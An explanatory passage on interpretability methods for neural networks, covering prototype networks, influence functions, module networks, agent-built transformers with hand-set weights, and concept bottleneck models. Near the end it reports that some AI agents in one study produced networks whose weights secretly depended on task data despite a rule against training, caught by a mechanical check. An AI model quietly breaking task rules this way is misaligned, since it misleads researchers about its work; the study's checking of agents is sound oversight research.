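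### Showing enough prototypes to guarantee the answer

Soria and colleagues propose adding prototypes to an explanation until it guarantees the decision. This produces a sufficient explanation whose conditions are about similarities to prototypes instead of pixels.

Their simplest method adds prototypes to the explanation in order of similarity, starting with the most similar. Every similarity not yet shown must then lie between zero and the lowest one shown. After each addition, the program assigns the remaining similarities the values in that range that most favour another class. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation is complete.

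If the explanation for image A shows only the royal beak, the other four similarities could each be anything up to 8. In the worst case, the crest is at 0 and the other three are at 8, which gives emperor 216 points and royal 120, so one prototype is not enough. The next highest similarity is 3, for the emperor's neck patch. Once the explanation includes it, the remaining three can be no higher than 3, and the worst case gives emperor 81 points and royal 95, so the two prototypes together guarantee the answer. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its low similarity limits the remaining three.

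The final layer is a weighted sum, so the program can find the worst case by simple arithmetic, without the slow solvers used for proofs about pixels.

The method can also use distances between prototypes to narrow the range of the hidden similarities. If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak prototype, and the two beak prototypes are 5 apart, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak prototype. The program collects such facts until they guarantee the class, then removes any unnecessary ones.

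Every image whose similarities meet the stated conditions is guaranteed to get the same class. For realistic networks, the list of conditions is often very long. The table gives the average number of prototypes that Soria and colleagues needed when adding them in order of similarity.

| Images | All decisions | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
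| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets (Oxford Pet) | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The network for 100 classes started with 1,000 prototypes, and a typical explanation had to include about nine-tenths of them. The method based on distances did worse on many wrong decisions. For misclassified birds, it needed all 98,000 combinations of a grid position and a prototype. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could warn users that a decision may be wrong.

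They conclude that nearly all explanations of the original kind, which show ten prototypes or fewer, are misleading. Their averages don't quite prove that, since many explanations could still be short when the average for correctly classified cars is 12.3. The guarantee is also stricter than most users need. Image B combines the beak of one species with the beak and neck patch of another, which is unlikely in a photograph of one penguin but might occur in a photograph of both species together. The program has to exclude all such combinations, including many that no photograph could produce. Still, someone who sees a few matching prototypes shouldn't assume that they determined the decision. The explanation should at least show the strongest evidence for the runner-up.

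### What makes two patches similar

Even a complete list of prototypes doesn't show why the network treats two patches as similar. A person who sees two matching bird heads will probably assume they match in shape or colour, but the network may be responding to something else.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this with image compression. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves slight distortions that people hardly notice. They then trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different encoder, on the mixture of compressed and ordinary photographs.

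The networks classified 80% to 82% of new photographs correctly when Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of the same species in the test set. Accuracy fell to between 45% and 50% on the original test photographs. The networks had evidently learned to use the distortions from compression as a sign of the species. In the paper's examples, the similarity to the best-matching prototype also dropped sharply without the distortions. The explanations showed sensible pairs of bird parts, so they did not reveal this.

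A hospital could run into the same problem if most of its images of one disease came from a single machine. Hoffmann and colleagues found that compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, largely removed the dependence. With this change, accuracy was about 75% to 77% on the partly compressed test set and 76% to 78% on the original one. The remedy only works for distortions that someone has anticipated.

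They also made the networks match a head prototype to a bird's stomach by adding noise too faint for people to see. The networks still classified the species correctly. For a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 encoder, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of a sample of 200 photographs. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rate to 34%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Someone has to design the noise, so the attack is weaker evidence about everyday use than the compression experiment.

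Changing one property of an image, such as its colour, and measuring the similarity again can show whether the similarity depends on that property. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) applies this to the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. If removing the colour from a patch hardly affects its similarity to a prototype of a red head, redness was not the reason for the match. A model that handles images and text could instead describe what the patches have in common, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that such a description shows only what this second model detects.

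A single prototype can also stand for several things at once. Michalski and colleagues show PIP-Net prototypes whose best matches mix throats and heads of different colours. Their program lets a user sort the matching patches into two groups, copy the prototype, and retrain only the two copies so that each responds to one group. It can also find prototypes to split by looking for separate clusters among the matching patches. Splitting makes the prototypes easier to name, but the network may still treat two patches in the same group as similar for a reason the user hasn't noticed.

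### Whether the network used the highlighted region

ProtoPNet locates a match by enlarging its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest values. This assumes that each position in the grid represents the corresponding part of the photograph. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show that this assumption can be false.

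Their network receives a picture of 3 by 3 pixels in which only the top left pixel is 1. Its first layer moves every value one place down and one place to the right, so the 1 lands in the centre. The next layer reduces the picture to a 2 by 2 grid and puts the 1 in the bottom right corner. Enlarging that grid would highlight the bottom right of the picture, although the value came from the top left.

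The example is artificial and doesn't show how often trained networks shift information that far. But in the encoders that ProtoPNet uses, a position in the final grid can receive information from the whole photograph, so a box around a bird's head doesn't prove that the network used only the head. Researchers can test this by changing the background and checking whether the similarity changes.

Wolf and colleagues replace the enlarged grid with Shapley scores, which assign each pixel a share of the distance between the image and a prototype. Removing the pixels with the highest Shapley scores changed that distance more than a thousand times as much as removing the pixels ranked highest by ProtoPNet's maps. However, like other removal tests, this one favours methods based on removal, such as Shapley scores, and uses images unlike the training data.

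The new maps were harder to read because they spread over large areas, including the background. Wolf and colleagues take this as a sign that the prototypes encode most of the image. If they are right, a box around one part of a bird is misleading, because the network has compared much more than that part. On chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's boxes were almost all in the background, where a doctor could learn nothing from them.

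### Prototype networks since ProtoPNet

Of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, 42 concern images and only two concern text. The most common problem in these papers is the quality and number of the prototypes. Fewer prototypes are easier to read, but more of them can make the network more accurate and the prototypes more specific. No one has a general method for choosing the number. Training the same network again can also produce different prototypes.

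Researchers have not agreed on how to test the explanations. Some measure how consistently a prototype marks the same body part, and others measure how stable the match is when the image changes. Few ask specialists to use the explanations for real work. Elhadri and colleagues found many proposals for better prototypes but no paper in their collection that addressed safety and practical use. They conclude that prototype networks are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation.

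The survey also describes how prototypes revealed a problem in a PIP-Net trained to classify skin lesions. The network had learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appeared next to some benign lesions in the training photographs. Anyone looking through the prototypes could see that it was using the patches, which have nothing to do with the disease. Researchers have built systems that let users reject such a prototype and then retrain the network so that it doesn't learn it again. However, the coloured patches were easy to recognise, unlike the compression distortions.

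*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) learns part prototypes without class labels. It starts from a large vision model that other researchers have trained and leaves its weights unchanged. For each image, DisParQ selects up to 16 prototypes from a stock of 1,024 and assigns each position in the image to exactly one of them. A short code records how each part looks in that image, for example which type of wheel it is. A second network must then reconstruct the original model's representation of the whole image from the selected prototypes, their positions and these codes.

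A simple classifier trained on the reconstruction reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for one trained on the original representation. On four collections of closely related categories, such as bird species and car models, its accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the original model's. On most measures, DisParQ was better at finding the same part in other images than other methods trained without labels. Pardyl and colleagues report that its prototypes were more consistent across images than those of methods that rely on language, and that a user study confirmed this.

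DisParQ solves part of the problem of missing evidence, because all the information the classifier receives about an image has to pass through the prototypes, positions and codes. The displayed explanation is still incomplete when it shows only the top four. The step from prototypes to reconstruction is also a neural network instead of a sum, so a reader can't add up the contributions as with ProtoPNet. Each position's representation comes from a model in which every part of the image can influence every other, so it is still unclear which region the network used.

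### Nearest neighbours in a trained network

People who cannot retrain their network can still look for similar past cases. They run the network on every training example and store the representation from one layer, usually the last before the output scores. For a new input, a program computes the representation from the same layer, measures its distance to all the stored ones and shows the closest few examples with their labels.

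The user chooses the layer, the measure of distance and the number of neighbours. The neighbours in an early layer may be pictures with similar colours, while those in a late layer may be pictures that the network treats as the same kind of object. The list of neighbours correctly shows which examples lie close together in the chosen layer, but it does not explain the output, because the network computed the output without using the neighbours.

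Suppose a bank's network represents each applicant by two numbers, and its last layer refuses anyone whose first number is at least 0.5. The network refuses a new applicant at (0.9, 5). One past customer is at (0.1, 5) and another is at (0.9, 0). The customer at (0.1, 5) is much closer to the new applicant, at a distance of 0.8 compared with 5. But the network would approve her, because it ignores the second number, which is the one she and the applicant share. The customer at (0.9, 0) has the same first number as the applicant, and only that number affected the decision.

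A user should therefore check the network's predictions for the neighbours as well as their labels. If those predictions differ from the one she wants to explain, the neighbours' resemblance to the new case is not the reason for it. Matching predictions are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

A designer can replace the network's last layer with a vote among the neighbouring cases, which makes those cases part of the calculation. The list of neighbours then fully explains the vote, but as Wolf and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain the representation that determined which cases were neighbours.

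### Influence functions

An auditor who suspects that bad records have spoiled the bank's network needs to know which training examples affected its answer. She could remove one example, retrain the network, and see how the answer changes, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate these changes without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

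Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. The estimate for removing example z is

change in the loss on the new case ≈ (1/n) × g_newᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all the examples, which describe how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying g_z by H⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would move if z were removed. The gradient g_new converts that movement into a change in the loss on the new case. A positive result means that removing z would increase this loss, so z helped.

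A model with one weight, w, is small enough to check. The bank predicts a customer's late payments as w times her number of loans. Its three past customers had 1 loan and 2 late payments, 2 loans and 2 late payments, and 4 loans and 9 late payments. Minimising the squared errors gives w = 2, so the model predicts 2 late payments for a new applicant with 1 loan. To estimate changes in this prediction instead of the loss, the auditor replaces g_new with the gradient of the prediction.

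| Customer removed | Estimated change in the prediction | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 loan, 2 late payments | 0 | 0 |
| 2 loans, 2 late payments | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| 4 loans, 9 late payments | −0.19 | −0.80 |

The past customer with 1 loan is identical to the new applicant on the model's only input, but removing her changes nothing because a weight of 2 already fits her exactly. The customer with 4 loans is the least similar to the applicant and has the largest effect. A search for similar cases and a search for influential ones would therefore rank these two customers in opposite orders.

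The table also shows how the estimate can fail. It is accurate for a slight reduction in an example's importance, but the auditor wants to know the effect of removing the example completely. The customer with 4 loans constrains the weight so much that H would be very different without her. In a dataset of thousands of ordinary customers, one person rarely matters that much, so the estimate is usually more accurate.

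A prototype in ProtoPNet is part of the calculation, so deleting it changes the output by a known amount. But the photograph that supplied the prototype may have made little difference. If Chen and colleagues had left that photograph out of the training data, projection might have picked a nearly identical patch from another one.

### How accurate the estimates are

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss. Training usually stops before that, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, so researchers add a constant to H to keep the calculation stable. For a network with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Practical methods therefore use a simplified version of H, which adds another source of error.

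Koh and Liang tested the estimates by removing training examples and retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates nearly matched the actual changes. For a small convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that they depended on details of the training.

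Retraining is a noisy test, because two training runs on the same data can give different outputs if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. The effect of removing one example out of a million may be much smaller than that difference. A tester can average over many runs, or remove large random groups of examples and check whether the estimates predict which removals change the output most.

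Bae, Ng and colleagues argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that much of the disagreement comes from testing the wrong prediction. They found that influence functions poorly predict the result of retraining a neural network from scratch. The estimates better match the result of adjusting the finished network to put less weight on the example, while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they were. An auditor can use such estimates to find records worth examining, but not to determine what a newly trained network would do.

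### Tracing a language model's answer to its training data

Retraining is even less practical for language models, so researchers have put considerable work into estimating influence instead. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential passages often shared words with the text under study in smaller models, but were more often related to it by theme in the largest ones. A passage's influence could nearly disappear when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which a search for shared words would not have revealed.

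In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems. The training documents that most influenced the model's answers to factual questions often contained the answer. Those that influenced its mathematical answers rarely did, but tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. Searching for documents that contain the answer would have missed most of the documents that influenced the mathematical answers.

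In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared two ways of searching more than 160 billion tokens of training text for passages behind the factual answers of a model with eight billion weights. A standard keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that affected the answer. To test for an effect, they trained the finished model on a passage for one more step and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. This is a real intervention, but the passage may have had a different effect during the original training.

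Other tools look only for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data within seconds. Its developers caution that a match does not show that the document caused the output. A publisher who finds her article this way knows the passage was in the training data, but the model might have produced the same sentence without it.

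Even a perfect retraining experiment might not settle her question. If a hundred other documents state the same fact, removing any one document, including her article, may leave the model's answer unchanged. The capped sum example had the same problem, with warning signs instead of documents. To find out whether the model learned the fact from these documents, a researcher would have to remove them all together.

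## Building a network from modules with named tasks

To check whether all the dogs in a photograph are black, a person can find the dogs, pick out the black ones, count both groups and compare the totals. A prototype network such as PIP-Net can't do this because it can't count. A designer can build a network from modules, each with one named subtask, such as finding or counting objects. Each module passes its result to the next, so a reader can inspect every step. These results explain the answer only if each module performs the subtask it is named for.

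### From a question to a network

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, described a system that assembles a new network for each question about a picture. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", it works as follows:

1. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, works out which words belong together and turns the question into a nested expression.
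2. Fixed rules replace each part of the expression with a module.
3. One module produces a heat map of the red shapes and another produces a heat map of the circles.
4. A third module shifts the heat from the circles to the area above them.
5. A fourth keeps only the places that are hot in both maps.
6. The last module turns the remaining heat into "yes" or "no".

The system reuses its modules, so every training question about red things helps train the module for "red". On artificial pictures of coloured shapes, it answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for a standard network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When Andreas and colleagues left the longest questions out of the training data, the system still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly.

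A module's name does not control what it does. Andreas and colleagues call the names a "notational convenience". A module labelled "cat" starts with random weights, and training rewards only correct final answers. The module is reused across many different questions, which pushes it somewhat towards responding to cats, because otherwise it would make many of the answers wrong. Andreas and colleagues looked at sample heat maps and found that the modules behaved as expected, but they did not measure how often.

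For real photographs, the system combined the modules' prediction with that of a network that read only the question. The modules alone scored 42.7%, and the full system scored 54.8%. An earlier network that never saw the picture had scored 48.8%, because one can often guess the answer, for example that a bear is brown. An explanation based on the heat maps would leave out what the system guessed from the question.

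The parser made mistakes too. It reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to an expression about "people" and "likely" that left out "work". A reader can at least see this kind of error in the program.

### Learning the layout

In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to choose the modules and their order. The network first imitates layouts derived from hand-written rules. It then tries other layouts, and training makes those that lead to correct answers more likely. On CLEVR, a large set of questions about computer-generated scenes, the network reached 78.9% accuracy after imitation and 83.7% after the second stage. Without imitation, it reached 69.0%.

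A layout can improve accuracy without being one that a person would choose. In one case, the second stage added a filter module to remove heat from a part of the picture with no objects in it. The modules also learned shortcuts. One was supposed to find a "metallic red thing" so that a later module could look to the right of it, but it also used the word "right" in the question. Hu and colleagues suggest that it used the word to concentrate on the left half of the picture, where an object is more likely to have something to its right. This strategy is sensible, but the module's named task doesn't fully describe it.

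Researchers still judged the modules mostly by looking at a few examples. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) went further and asked people to rate how clear the reasoning was and to detect the network's failures from the modules' outputs. Clarity ratings measure plausibility. Detecting failures is a more useful test, but it doesn't check whether each module does its own task.

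### The right answer from the wrong steps

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, carried out that check. Their opening example is the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes the program

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

In their image network, a separate object detector proposes boxes around possible objects, and each module gives every box a probability. The table uses a hypothetical photograph of a black dog and a brown dog to compare correct modules with an invented set that reaches the same answer in a different way.

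| Step | Correct modules | Faulty modules |
|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | black dog 1, brown dog 1 | black dog 1, brown dog 0 |
| filter[black] | black dog 1, brown dog 0 | black dog 0.5, brown dog 0 |
| Count of dogs | 2 | 2 |
| Count of black dogs | 1 | 1 |
| equal | false | false |

The faulty find module misses the brown dog, but the count is still 2. This can happen if the count module receives the boxes' representations as well as their probabilities. The encoder mixes information between boxes, so the representation of the black dog may include the number of dogs in the photograph. In the example, the count module multiplies each probability by that number and adds the products. This gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2 for the dogs and 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 1 for the black dogs.

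Someone reading the program would think the network had found two dogs and counted them. The find module's output does take part in the calculation, so it meets the nativeness condition, but the module's name is inaccurate. An intervention would expose the fault, because correcting the module's output to give the brown dog a probability of 1 makes the count jump to 4.

Training on final answers alone doesn't correct this, because the answer is already right. A count module that only added up the probabilities would give 1. The network would then misjudge a sentence such as "There are two dogs", and training would push the find module to include the brown dog.

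### Module-wise faithfulness in images

Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. They tested this on NLVR2, a dataset in which a network has to say whether a sentence about two photographs is true. They gave the network correct programs, so that parsing errors could not affect the result. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have returned. The test treats a proposed box as matching an expert's box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together, and it treats a module as selecting a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The scores are

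precision = selected boxes that match an expert's box / all selected boxes

recall = experts' boxes that match a selected box / all experts' boxes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A find module that returns only the black dog has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Subramanian and colleagues averaged the F1 scores over the examples. The best possible average was 0.89 instead of 1, because the object detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object.

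In the results, the "with-relation" module keeps objects that have a stated relation to another object, and the "relocate" module moves from an object to something connected with it, such as from a dog to its tongue.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Overall F1 | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
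| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pre-trained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The basic network's count module, Layer-count, receives the image representations. The network was almost as accurate as LXMERT, the model it was built on, which scored 71.7% without modules. But its modules had an overall F1 of only 0.11, so its steps were a very poor guide to how it reached its answers. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the count module still returned the correct number, three.

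Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has no weights of its own, so it cannot make up for a bad find module. It also counts two overlapping boxes around one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Graph-count also ignores the image representations, but it uses fewer than 300 weights to learn to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes. It was as faithful as Sum-count overall and slightly more accurate.

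Another problem was that language encoders mix information between words. A find module that receives the representation of "car" from "red car" might return only the red cars, leaving the filter module nothing to remove. In one example, a module meant to find llamas found none, apparently because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama in the picture was eating. Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words before the encoder processed the sentence, and the module then found the llamas.

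Before the main training, they also trained the find and filter modules on another dataset, which had questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and labelled boxes showing which objects the modules should select. Together with the isolated words, this raised the overall F1 to 0.47. The network was then 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the one with Layer-count.

An F1 of 0.47 is still far below 0.89, so a user can't rely on any single step of the improved network. The score is low partly because the measure is strict. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising modules for selecting boxes that overlapped an expert's box only partly, the improved network scored 0.62 and the basic one 0.25. The improved find module's score also varied between objects, with 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

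The measure does not distinguish a module that has the wrong task from one that does the right task badly. A module that looks for safety pins but misses them gets the same low score as one that looks for something else. A high score also does not prove that later modules use the output, since a count module could receive perfect boxes and still rely on the image representations. A tester should therefore also remove one box by hand and check whether the count falls by one. With Sum-count, the count must fall by one if the box had a probability of 1.

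### Module-wise faithfulness in text

Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar test on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, one module finds the touchdowns and another picks the one with the largest number. Each find module divides a total probability of 1 among the words of the passage. For 215 questions, the researchers marked the stretches of text that each module should have selected. The score is

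−(log q₁ + log q₂ + …)

where qᵢ is the probability that the module gives to the words of correct stretch i. Lower scores are better. If a report mentions two touchdowns and the module gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is 1.39. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the score rises to 2.41. The best possible score depends on the number of stretches, so the scores are useful for comparing networks on the same questions but have no fixed ideal value.

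| Network | Answer score (F1, %) | Module score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with a direct-answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs and supervised modules | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The direct-answer module reads the answer from the passage and skips all the other steps. Including it improved the answers but made the other modules less faithful, because the network could bypass them and they received less training.

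Supervising modules improved faithfulness without making the answers less accurate. The extra labels came from simple rules and covered only the modules that find numbers and dates, but the general find module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6 (lower is better).

Leaving out the sorting and comparison modules forces other modules to do their tasks. Without a module that picks the largest number, for example, the find module has to select only the longest touchdown instead of all the touchdowns. Subramanian and colleagues say that this made faithfulness worse, which is true compared with the supervised network's score of 6.5 but not with the 11.2 of the network without supervision.

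More faithful modules did not always make networks better at unfamiliar questions. On images, the least faithful network tended to handle longer programs and new combinations of modules best. On text, however, supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3 when Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums.

### Language models that write the program

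Module networks need training for each kind of task. Two systems published in 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT, avoid this by using a large language model to write a program that calls existing tools. *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ViperGPT writes Python code, while VisProg uses a more restricted format. The paper presents a later system, VLAgent, which has 21 tools. Six of them rely on trained networks, such as those that locate objects or answer questions about a picture. The rest are ordinary code for operations such as cropping an image or counting the boxes in a list.

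The counting tool returns the length of the list it receives. If the object detector misses the brown dog, the count is 1, and the intermediate results show where the error began. The same error could go unseen in the module network with Layer-count.

The program shows only the steps between tools. It doesn't show why the detector missed the dog, because each trained tool is as opaque as any other network. This matters more when a single tool handles more of the task. For the NLVR2 sentences that Subramanian and colleagues used, VLAgent has no tool for locating or counting objects, so it can only send questions about each picture to a network and combine the answers. If one of those questions is "Are all the dogs black?", that network alone does everything the module program had divided into steps.

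The language model that writes the program can also make mistakes. When Xu and colleagues asked whether two people in a picture had the same gender, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that located the people but then cropped the picture to the same girl twice and compared her gender with itself. The mistake was easy to find because the program showed the steps that were actually carried out.

VLAgent checks each program for errors and fixes them before running it. Other methods, such as captions of the picture and additional models, then produce alternative answers, and the system returns the answer with the highest confidence score. Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier systems of this kind. However, the final answer may differ from the one the program computed, so a user who wants an explanation should check that the two agree, for the same reason that the heat maps of Andreas and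 colleagues did not fully explain their system's answers.

*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey by Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between models that choose from a fixed set of tools and newer ones that write code for a custom analysis. A model asked to rearrange a room might write code that draws a floor plan and tries different positions for the furniture. Such code is a reliable record of what the computer ran, and another person can run it again. But it doesn't show why the network that wrote it chose those steps, so the survey's description of it as a transparent and verifiable record of the model's thought process is too strong. A user can learn something about the reasons for those choices by rewording the question and checking whether the code changes.

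### Networks with hand-written weights

Modules drift from their names because training determines what they do. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, avoids training and calculates the weights of every module from its intended task. To find the smallest number in a list, one module stores the first number, another compares the stored number with each later one, and a third ends the process. The comparison uses the formula

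min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2

A small network can compute this exactly, because |a − b| is the sum of the outputs of two units that replace negative totals with zero, one receiving a − b and the other b − a. For the list 7, 4, 9, the stored number is 7, then (7 + 4 − 3) / 2 = 4, then (4 + 9 − 5) / 2 = 4. A reader can see the stored number after every step. But someone has to know an algorithm for the task and translate it into weights.

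Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave this work to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code over many steps. In each of 30 to 50 rounds, the agent writes code to set the weights of a small transformer, runs a fixed test and revises the code based on the accuracy. The agent is not allowed to do any training. Each part's purpose is chosen before its weights are set, whereas researchers who look for circuits in a trained network have to work out what each part does.

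Mehta and colleagues tried the method on 13 tasks with a known algorithm, such as multiplication, sorting and rewriting dates. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs produced a network that answered 2,000 new examples without an error. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeating the step

(A, B) → (|A − B|, min(A, B))

until one number is 0. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12) and (0, 12), so the answer is 12. Three units carry out the step, and the network repeats them 1,000 times.

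Once a network was accurate, the agent usually made it smaller. The smallest perfect networks by Opus 5.5 had a median of 166 weights, compared with 41,600 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A patient person could check a network of 166 weights but not one of 100,000, even if an agent wrote every weight for a stated reason.

The method worked less well for language, where no complete algorithm is known. The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative contains 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". A network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require was right 87.3% of the time. The networks for recognising paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer. These networks can be read, but they consist mostly of lists of keywords.

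Reading the network can still reveal faults in the data. In another experiment, the agent wrote features of a story's words to predict brain activity in people listening to it. The correlation between predicted and measured activity jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, but the new features recorded only how far into the story each word came. The measured activity tended to start high and end low in every scan, whatever the story was about, and the features had picked up this pattern.

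### Rebuilding a network from a description

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether a short text could convey how a network works. Opus 5.5 read the code of the best network for each task and described it in at most 200 words. A new session of the same model then built a network from only the description and the task. For comparison, other sessions built one from the task alone.

All the rebuilt networks for the 13 algorithmic tasks were perfectly accurate, but so were those built without a description. Accuracy therefore can't be used to judge the descriptions in these tasks. Size is more informative. The rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals on average, while those built without a description had 2,043 times as many, so the descriptions evidently conveyed something about the compact design. But similar size doesn't prove that two networks compute the answer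 by the same steps, and comparing their outputs can't show whether they do, because all the outputs are correct.

The networks make mistakes on the language tasks, so one can compare their errors. The rebuilt networks were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Their errors correlated with the originals' errors at 0.74, compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description.

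A 185-word description of a much larger program, which predicts activity in the visual part of the brain, conveyed only part of its method. The original program's predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.488, and the rebuilt versions averaged 0.451. A standard set of image filters reached 0.430, so the rebuilt versions recovered little more than a third of the original's improvement over the filters. When Mehta and colleagues removed the part of the predictions that the filters could explain, the rebuilt versions agreed more with one another than with the original. The sessions had apparently interpreted the description in the same way, which differed from the code.

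The same language model wrote and read the descriptions, so the reading session may have filled gaps in the text with background knowledge it shared with the writing session. The test also doesn't show that a person would understand the descriptions. A stricter test would have a different model or a human programmer rebuild the network, and would compare the values inside the two networks as well as their outputs.

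The claim that the weights are interpretable rests largely on audits by language models, although Mehta and colleagues themselves also inspected networks. Opus 5.5 judged whether each network followed the rules, including networks it had written itself. The software could not prevent an agent from secretly training a network, so the researchers added a mechanical check. They reran the code with altered task data and looked for changes in the weights. No network by Opus 5.5 failed this check, though 31 of 1,334 could not be tested. Of the 1,341 networks by Sonnet 5.5, 84 had weights that depended on the task data, and another 215 could not be tested. The researchers excluded the networks they found to have broken the rules.

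The mechanical check shows that the weights did not come from the task data, but not that the agent's explanation of them is correct. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on those explanations being faithful and that stronger agents will need continued checking. They also warn that a perfect test score does not guarantee a correct answer for every input. They tested their networks for the greatest common divisor, for example, only on numbers of up to three digits. These networks are small enough that a reader can check them without relying on the agent's explanation, either by working through the weights or by testing all one million permitted pairs of numbers.

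## Making a network decide through named concepts

A radiologist grading knee arthritis looks for signs such as bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. A concept bottleneck model similarly estimates named properties first, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Unlike most modules, it is trained with a label for every named property, which ties the names more closely to the values. But the values can still carry information that the names leave out.

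### From an X-ray to concepts to a grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary network into one of these models. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit for each concept. The part of the network before that layer, g, turns an input x into concept values, and the part after it, f, turns those values into an answer:

x → g(x) → f(g(x))

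Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the concept values are from their labels, and the task loss measures how far the answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, while f learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two parts work together only after training.
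- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the values that g produces.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. The smaller λ is, the closer the result comes to an ordinary network.

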